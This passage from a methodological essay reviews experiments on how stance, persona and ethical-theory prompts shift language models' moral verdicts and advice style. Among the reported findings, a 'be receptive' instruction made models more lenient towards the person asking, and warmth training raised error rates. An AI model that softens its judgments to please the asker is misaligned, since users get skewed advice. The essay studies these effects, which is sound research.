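A rewrite that preserves the verdict may still change something else. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make a film review begin with a vowel, it changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend". When they asked it to undo the change, it wrote "My ex-girlfriend".

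Their solution is to leave the original out of the comparison. In a stance study, a model would rewrite a plain answer in a reflective style, then rewrite the result in a plain style. If *R* is a reader's rating, the effect of the reflective style is the average of

*R*(reflective rewrite) − *R*(plain rewrite of the reflective rewrite)

Both texts have been through the rewriter, so a correction it always makes appears in both and cancels out. Reber and colleagues tested the method by adding typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. An initial vowel then seemed to lower the score a model gave a review, both when they compared the original reviews and when they compared each review with a single rewrite. With the second rewrite, the apparent effect almost disappeared.

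The method would be a good way to remove any advantage that fluency gave the receptive replies. But it assumes that the rewriter makes the same unwanted changes whichever way it changes the style, and that those changes affect ratings independently of the style. The first assumption is doubtful for verdicts. A rewriter might soften the blame when asked for a reflective style and harden it when asked for a plain one, so someone still has to check the verdicts.

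### Deciding first and phrasing later

A developer who wants a reflective chatbot needs to know whether the model can adopt that style without changing its verdicts. Isley and colleagues compared two ways to do this. They either told the model to be receptive from the start or had it answer normally and then revise its draft.

They measured the results with a deference score, based on the difference between a model's answer to a post in the user's own words and its answer to a third-person version. A judge model scored each pair 1 if the first-person answer put less fault on the asker, 0 if the third-person answer did, and ½ if they assigned the same fault. Let *a* be the share of posts that scored 1 and *b* the share that scored 0. The average is then

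*D* = *a* + ½(1 − *a* − *b*) = ½ + ½(*a* − *b*)

Here *a* − *b* is the net shift towards leniency when the asker tells the story, so the deference score is one half plus half the net shift. Doubling the score and subtracting 1 recovers the shift. These are the results for 200 posts, with shifts calculated from the rounded scores:

| Model | Instructions | Deference score (95% interval) | Net shift towards leniency |
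|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 0.47 (0.45 to 0.50) | −6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Be receptive | 0.56 (0.53 to 0.59) | 12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Answer, then revise | 0.48 (0.45 to 0.50) | −4 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | None | 0.49 (0.46 to 0.51) | −2 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Be receptive | 0.54 (0.52 to 0.56) | 8 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Answer, then revise | 0.50 (0.48 to 0.52) | 0 points |

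Claude's rise from 0.47 to 0.56 is an 18-point change in the net shift. Gemini's change was 10 points. An instruction about how to talk to the user had made both models more lenient towards the person telling the story. Revising a draft avoided most of this, even though it raised receptiveness by 1.4 standard deviations for Claude and 2.1 for Gemini. The revised answers were kinder too, but their scores hardly moved, which makes it less likely that the judge had scored a kind tone as leniency.

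Deciding first may not be what kept the verdicts stable. The revision prompt also told the model to keep its draft's verdict. The paper's supplement describes the direct prompt as asking for the same thing, but the printed prompt says only that the techniques "are not for conceding, splitting the difference, or winning". The two methods therefore differed in their instructions as well as their order. Testing a direct prompt that explicitly tells the model to keep the verdict would help separate the effects of order and instructions.

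A score near 0.50 is also weaker evidence of stable verdicts than it seems. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out, as in any net shift, and the judge's instructions to prefer "same" when unsure pull the score towards 0.50. The score could also stay at 0.50 if a prompt made the model more lenient in both versions of every post. To find out whether users would get different advice, the researcher has to compare verdicts on the same version with and without the prompt.

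A developer can adapt the decide-first design to test a stance prompt:

1. Under both the plain prompt and the stance prompt, the model states its verdict, any conditions and its grounds in a sentence or two.
2. In a new conversation without the stance prompt, a model turns each decision into a full reply in the same specified style.
3. Blinded raters label the decisions and the replies, and count how often the phrasing step changed a verdict.

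If the decisions differ by more than the noise floor, the style of the full replies can't be the cause, because the model hadn't written them yet. The short decisions may still vary a little in tone. Asking for a decision first could also change the verdict, as moving the explanation ahead of the verdict did in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests. As with forced choices, the developer still needs ordinary free-form answers to learn what the model would tell users.

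The same procedure could be useful in a product. If the developer wants only the reflective tone, the model can decide under the plain prompt and then phrase its answer under the wise-advisor prompt. If the advisor's standpoint is supposed to inform the advice, the model has to decide under the wise-advisor prompt too.

### Crossing the stance with the style

To let the model answer in one step, the developer can vary the stance and the style independently and run all four combinations. Leaving out the style instruction wouldn't hold the style fixed, because the wise-advisor prompt already encourages a reflective tone. Each prompt should therefore ask for either a short, direct answer or the calm, reflective tone of the tone-only prompt. Suppose these are the shares of answers that fault the asker, again with invented numbers:

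| | Direct style | Reflective style |
|---|---|---|
| No stance | 40% | 45% |
| Wise advisor | 47% | 48% |

The wise advisor stance adds 7 points in the direct style but only 3 in the reflective style. Similarly, the reflective style adds 5 points without the stance but only 1 with it. This may be because both instructions lead the model to consider the other person in the dispute, so either one adds little when the other is already present.

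The share rises by 8 points from the top left of the table to the bottom right. The stance accounts for 7 of those points if it is added first and 3 if it is added second, and the style accounts for the rest. Both calculations are correct, and the data give no reason to prefer either. The developer could average them and report 5 points for the stance and 3 for the style, but that is only a convention for dividing an effect that the two instructions partly share. The share is 2 points higher for the wise advisor in the direct style than for the reflective style alone. That difference shows which instruction had more effect on its own, but it doesn't measure how much the stance adds to either style.

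Reporting all four numbers is better. A developer whose chatbot already has a reflective style should expect the wise-advisor prompt to add about 3 points of blame, while one with a blunt chatbot should expect about 7. The developer also needs to measure the style of the answers, because a model told to be both wise and brief may not follow both instructions. If the wise-advisor answers in the first column are longer and more hedged than the plain ones, the 7 points still include some effect of style.

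Effects that depend on the conditions also occur in real experiments. An earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim et al., 2025) reported that warmth training raised the error rate by 7.6 points on the original questions and by 11.0 points when the user also stated a belief, so neither figure is the effect of warmth in general.

Detecting a difference between two effects takes a large sample. With 300 dilemmas, one run per combination and 15% of verdicts flipping, each stance effect in the invented table has a margin of error of a little over 4 points. If those errors are independent, the difference between the effects has a margin of about 6 points. The estimated effects, 7 and 3 points, differ by only 4, so the true effect of the stance could be the same in both styles. The developer would need roughly 700 dilemmas to bring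 that margin below 4 points, and about twice as many for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

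## What experiments with ethical and persona prompts have found

No published experiment seems to have given a model a wise-advisor or impartial-spectator prompt and measured its verdicts and style separately. The receptiveness instructions that Isley and colleagues tested made two models more lenient, but those instructions specified a tone rather than a standpoint. The other experiments used prompts that resemble stance prompts to varying degrees, and few included the controls described above.

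The nearest thing to a test of an impartial spectator is a side experiment in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick rated contested dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole on a scale from 1 (the narrator is strongly to blame) to 5 (the other party is). They answered as an outside observer, as the narrator, or as the narrator's opponent. These are the average ratings over 100 assigned personas:

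| Viewpoint | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator | 3.30 | 3.83 |
| Outside observer | 2.72 | 2.71 |
| Opponent | 1.82 | 2.28 |

Both models favoured whichever party they were playing, and the observer's ratings fell in between. We would expect at least this much from an impartial stance. But the comparison doesn't include a plain prompt, so it can't show whether the observer instruction changed the model's answers. It also covers only ratings, not style.

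The observer's position wasn't very stable either. When the researchers reversed the order of the two options, Llama's observer rating rose by 0.34 points, not much less than the 0.43-point gap between the observer and the opponent. GPT-4o's rating changed by only 0.13 points.

### Native-speaker personas

Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, came much closer to measuring both kinds of change, although their persona had no ethical content. They used 600 questions from a public forum on interpersonal skills, divided equally between work, friends, relationships and family. For example, one person wanted to know how to ask a father-in-law to stop entering the house unannounced.

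Eight models answered the questions, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and three sizes of Gemma 4. The experiment covered twelve languages besides English. The plain prompt was an instruction to answer in English and give only the direct answer. The persona prompt added one opening sentence, such as "You are a native Korean speaker." In another condition, the model received the question in one of the twelve languages, answered in that language, and then translated its answer into English.

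To measure style, Won and Hu counted words in 12 dictionary categories and had GPT-4o rate five qualities of each answer, including formality and attention to people's feelings. GPT-4o also rated how much practical guidance each answer gave, such as help with planning or solving problems.

The recommended action came from a separate forced choice. Confrontation meant raising the issue directly with the other person or an authority figure. Disengagement meant pausing or reducing contact, and redirection meant taking a less direct route, such as mediation. The last five rows of the table give differences, in standardised units, from the plain English answers.

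| Measure | Plain prompt | Persona | Answered in the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose confrontation | 34.1% | 32.3% | 28.8% |
| Chose redirection | 52.0% | 53.4% | 57.6% |
| Chose disengagement | 13.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Attention to feelings | 0 | −0.59 | −0.38 |
| Emotional expressiveness | 0 | −0.48 | −0.30 |
| Tentative words | 0 | −0.19 | −0.21 |
| Positive tone | 0 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Practical guidance | 0 | −0.98 | −0.54 |

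Won and Hu's conclusion that personas favour confrontation over redirection holds only in comparison with answers generated in the native language. Compared with the plain prompt, the persona slightly reduced confrontation, and they did not mark this change as significant in their test against that prompt. One chart does mark the persona's figures as significant, apparently for the comparison with native-language answers. All five style and guidance differences were significant. Adding one sentence about a native speaker therefore clearly changed how the advice read but had little effect on the average choice.

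The average shift is small because larger shifts in opposite directions partly cancel out. Personas for the three East Asian languages chose confrontation 28.0% of the time, compared with 37.0% for the three Germanic languages. Both groups' choices differed significantly from those made under the plain prompt. Won and Hu stress that this isn't evidence about how real speakers behave.

Most of the native-language effect seems to come from the language of the question. When models received the question in the other language but had to answer in English, they chose confrontation 30.1% of the time. When they received an English question that had been translated into the other language and back, the rate was 35.4%, so translation errors probably don't explain the effect.

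The models made these choices separately from their open answers, so the choices may not match the advice. In one published example, a small Gemma model answering a question about financial inequality in a relationship chose confrontation under the Dutch persona and redirection when it worked in Dutch. Both open answers advised the user to talk to their partner, and the answer in Dutch even suggested a line that counts as confrontation under the study's definition: "I feel insecure when we make large purchases without discussing them first." Someone would have to label the open answers to find out how often the advice itself changed.

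The fall in practical guidance is the largest effect in the table. It is more than a stylistic change, because users get less help carrying out the advice, though it may partly reflect shorter answers. The size of the fall varied widely between models, from −0.15 for Claude Opus 4.6 to −1.39 for Gemma 4 31B.

Won and Hu tried two other wordings of the persona on 100 questions, with two models. Both wordings again led to more confrontation than native-language generation, though the size of the difference varied. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with GPT-4o on the direction of all five style differences between persona and native-language answers. These checks make the style results fairly convincing. But each model answered each question only once per condition, so we can't tell how often an individual recommendation would change if the same prompt were run again.

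### Personas with values of their own

A persona described only as a native speaker of Korean could hold almost any moral view. The main experiment in *Synthetic Socratic Debates* used more specific personas that combined age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. The researchers sampled 500 personas and had four models rate blame in 131 dilemmas that had divided human judges.

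Ideology and personality made the most difference. In most of the models, libertarian-left personas blamed the narrator least and authoritarian-right personas blamed the narrator most. Social class had no significant effect on GPT-4o's ratings. The researchers wrote all the personas to the same template, so neither the added text nor the request to play a part can easily explain the differences between personas.

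Comparisons with no persona are harder to interpret. GPT-4o's average rating without a persona was 2.86, and it assigned the narrator more blame with every group of personas. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 assigned less blame with a persona than without one. If personas as different as a young libertarian and an old authoritarian all shift a model's ratings in the same direction, part of the effect probably comes from having any persona at all. A placebo prompt would have shown how large that part was.

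The researchers also had pairs of personas that disagreed about a dilemma debate it for up to five rounds, and a model judge scored each turn for appeals to logic, emotion and authority. Appeals to logic dominated throughout, but libertarian-left personas appealed more to emotion and authoritarian ones more to authority. So both the verdicts and the style varied with ideology. However, the style scores came only from debates between personas that had disagreed, so they don't show how the original, single-turn judgments differed in style.

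One result from the debates is a useful warning about inferring confidence from style. As the debates went on, the models assigned a higher probability to their chosen ratings, whether or not they had changed sides. Over the same turns, the scores for all three kinds of appeal generally fell. The models were becoming surer of their ratings while arguing for them less forcefully. (Some of the added certainty may have come simply from seeing their own earlier ratings in the conversation.)

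*Synthetic Socratic Debates* doesn't separate the effect of a persona from random variation in each model's answers. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) focused on that separation in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*. They had each of 15 models answer the 30 items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire ten times as each of 100 personas, on a scale from 0 to 5. The questionnaire asks people how relevant various considerations are to right and wrong and how far they agree with general moral statements.

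Let *σ* be the standard deviation of a model's ten ratings of one item as one persona. Let *τ* be the standard deviation, across the 100 personas, of their average ratings of one item. Costa and colleagues averaged both and defined

robustness = 1 / mean *σ*

susceptibility = mean *τ*

Robustness ranged from about 3.3 to 108, so repeated ratings varied by about 0.3 points in the least robust models and by less than 0.01 in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Susceptibility ranged only from 0.66 to 1.04. Even in the noisiest models, then, changing the persona moved the ratings at least twice as much as repeating the question did. Random variation affects the susceptibility scores less than it affects individual ratings, because averaging ten ratings reduces it from 0.3 points to about 0.1.

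This is strong evidence that personas change moral ratings by more than chance. Because robustness varied 33-fold across models, a noise floor measured on one model can't be used for another. Costa and colleagues ran the experiment at a temperature of 0.1 and found that robustness fell rapidly at higher temperatures, so a chatbot at a more usual setting would be noisier.

It is less clear how the ratings apply to advice. A model can agree that people should respect authority without judging who is right in a particular quarrel. The prompt also told models that they were "roleplaying", so their ratings may only be predictions of how a character would answer. Many personas imply particular values, whereas "wise" and "impartial" leave most values open, so a wise-advisor prompt may not move ratings by a similar amount.

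### Asking for a moral philosopher

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, tested a character closer to a wise advisor. They gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas in three ways: asking directly, asking for step-by-step reasoning, and asking for a reply as a moral philosopher. They collected three answers to each prompt. A model judge then placed each explanation on Kohlberg's six-stage scale of moral development, which runs from avoiding punishment (Stage 1) through following rules (Stage 4) to universal ethical principles (Stage 6).

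The judge placed 86% of the explanations at Stages 5 and 6, whereas about half of human reasoning falls at Stage 4 by the norms that Kasat and colleagues used. Their Stage 4 figures are not fully consistent. The overall distribution has 10% of answers at Stage 4, but the breakdown by model shows Stage 4 answers from only two models, at about 11% each. In both sets of figures, the great majority of explanations are at the top of the scale.

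The philosopher prompt raised the average stage from 5.20 to 5.61, but the difference across the three prompts wasn't significant (*p* = 0.15). Kasat and colleagues conclude that high-stage language is "baked in, not prompted out". That conclusion is too strong for a non-significant result from 13 models whose scores were already near the top of the scale. The rise of 0.41 is larger than the standard deviation under either prompt, so a real effect is quite possible. But the step-by-step prompt, which has no ethical content, raised the average to 5.48, about two thirds as much. If the rise is real, most of it probably doesn't depend on the philosopher persona.

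The explanations also stayed at much the same level across the dilemmas, with averages between 5.28 and 5.61, but the choices changed. Nearly all of them broke a rule in the trolley, stolen-food and broken-promise dilemmas, and nearly all followed one in the dilemma about whether a doctor should tell the truth. An appeal to universal principles is therefore a poor guide to a model's verdict.

Kasat and colleagues report a fairly strong overall association between stage and choice (Cramér's *V* = 0.61, on a scale from 0 to 1). Some of this association could come from pooling the dilemmas, because both the average stage and the usual choice vary by dilemma.

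They also found that some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave Stage 5 or 6 explanations for choices more typical of Stage 3 or 4. They call this "moral decoupling" and regard it as incoherent, but I would put less weight on it.

 Kohlberg's stages describe how people justify a choice, not which choice they make, so a principled argument for obeying a rule isn't necessarily incoherent.

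The experiment didn't test whether the philosopher prompt changed any choices. It does support caution in interpreting an answer's style and stated grounds, because models use the language of rights and universal principles without being asked to. That language is therefore weak evidence that a stance prompt had any effect on the answer.

### Prompts that name a theory

Telling a model to answer as a moral philosopher leaves the verdict open, but telling it to follow utilitarianism nearly dictates that it endorse sacrificing one person to save five. If the model then endorses the sacrifice, it has followed an instruction, and we learn little about what it would conclude if told to answer as a wise or impartial character.

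*Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared nine such framings with a default prompt. The researchers gave 14 models 27 variations on the trolley problem, many of them absurd, and required them to answer "Yes" (pull the lever) or "No" and then explain. They also checked by hand whether each explanation contradicted its answer.

| Framing | Answered "Yes" | Explanation contradicted answer |
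|---|---|---|
| Default | 66% | 8% |
| Utilitarianism | 82% | 5% |
| Virtue ethics | 80% | 5% |
| Altruism | 76% | 6% |
| Fairness and equality | 67% | 6% |
| Deontology | 63% | 14% |
| Egoism | 61% | 8% |
| Safety first | 44% | 7% |
| Obeying the law | 37% | 7% |
| Family loyalty | 31% | 9% |

Each rate comes from 378 answers, one for each combination of model and dilemma. Without repeated runs, there is no estimate of how much the rates vary by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall of 35 points under the family loyalty framing. These framings clearly can change verdicts.

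It is harder to say which part of a framing was responsible. The utilitarian framing was a single sentence, while the virtue framing contained several rules and the deontological framing often included a ban on harming innocents. The default prompt already described the model as "an ethics expert", so the experiment measures the effect of adding a theory to an ethical role, not the effect of the role itself.

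The fairness and equality framing, which is the closest to an impartial spectator, raised the overall rate by only 1 point. Ding and colleagues report a much larger change on a choice between a cat and five lobsters, where the share who saved the lobsters rose from 41% by default to 81% under this framing. But these figures are not reliable enough to show that the small net shift hid a large change. Neither percentage is a possible share of 14 answers, and an appendix lists the framing's largest deviation as near zero on a set of dilemmas that includes this one.

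Under deontology, about one explanation in seven contradicted the answer it accompanied, so a rater who read only the explanation would have recorded the wrong verdict. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models stated a rule against harming innocents and then decided by the consequences when the stakes were high.

A prompt can also push a model towards a theory without naming it. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) used this approach to test whether three fairly small models were consistent within deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. For each of four scenarios, the researchers wrote three sentences in the spirit of each theory, added them to the scenario one at a time, and asked, "Is this morally correct?" Gemini agents and human annotators translated the 108 answers into logical statements, and the researchers compared answers to the same scenario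 under the same theory.

The paper reports contradictions in up to 78% of pairs. The 78% is seven of nine pairs, all from one scenario under deontology, in which someone lies to their dying mother, who has dementia, about her husband's death. Across all four scenarios, the rate was 25% for deontology. For utilitarianism, the results for each scenario give an overall rate of about 19%, although the paper prints 22%.

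These contradictions aren't the same as flips. In the dementia scenario, "Is this morally correct?" referred to lying in one prompt and to telling the truth in another. The first prompt included the objection that lying violates the duty to tell the truth. The second included the objection that telling the truth puts a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person.

Llama's final verdict under both prompts was that it depends. The researchers counted a contradiction because one answer made the verdict depend on motives and consequences, and the other on weighing honesty against harm. A coder recording verdicts would probably have seen no reversal.

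Nokhiz and colleagues showed that small models' moral statements can change when a prompt supplies a different argument. Because they had only one answer per prompt, they can't tell how much of the change was due to chance. A model that responds to a new argument also isn't necessarily being inconsistent.

### Which controls the experiments used

The table compares the six studies on five of the precautions from earlier sections. "Unclear" means that a paper's main text doesn't settle the point.

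| Study | Repeated runs | Placebo prompt | Reversed order | Free text | Blinded scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won and Hu | No | No | No | Yes, but not labelled for action | Yes, for style |
| *Synthetic Socratic Debates* | Unclear | No | Yes | Scored in debates | Unclear |
| Costa and colleagues | Ten | No | No | Requested, not scored | Not needed for numerical ratings |
| Kasat and colleagues | Three | No | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
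| Ding and colleagues | No | No | No | Only after a forced answer | Unclear |
| Nokhiz and colleagues | No | No | No options to reverse | Yes | Unclear |

The lack of placebo prompts matters least when a study compares personas written to one template, such as libertarian and authoritarian ones, and more when it compares a persona with a plain or default prompt. For example, Won and Hu can't say whether "You are a keen gardener" would have reduced the advice's attention to feelings as much as "You are a native Korean speaker" did.

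None of the studies combined repeated runs with verdicts taken from ordinary free-text advice. Costa and colleagues measured noise well, but on a questionnaire. Kasat and colleagues collected three answers per prompt but didn't report how often a model's choice varied among them. So we can't estimate from this work what share of users would get different advice under any of these prompts.

Prompts that name only a wise or impartial character have the least evidence. Nobody compared the outside observer prompt with a plain prompt, and nobody reported the choices made under the philosopher prompt separately. The large verdict shifts came from prompts that supplied a theory, a loyalty or a set of values, so they are a poor basis for predicting the effect of "Answer as a wise advisor would".

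Won and Hu's design could test that prompt with modest changes. A researcher could replace the native-speaker sentence with the wise-advisor sentence, add the gardener placebo, run every prompt at least twice with the three actions in different orders, and have blinded raters label the action recommended in each open answer.
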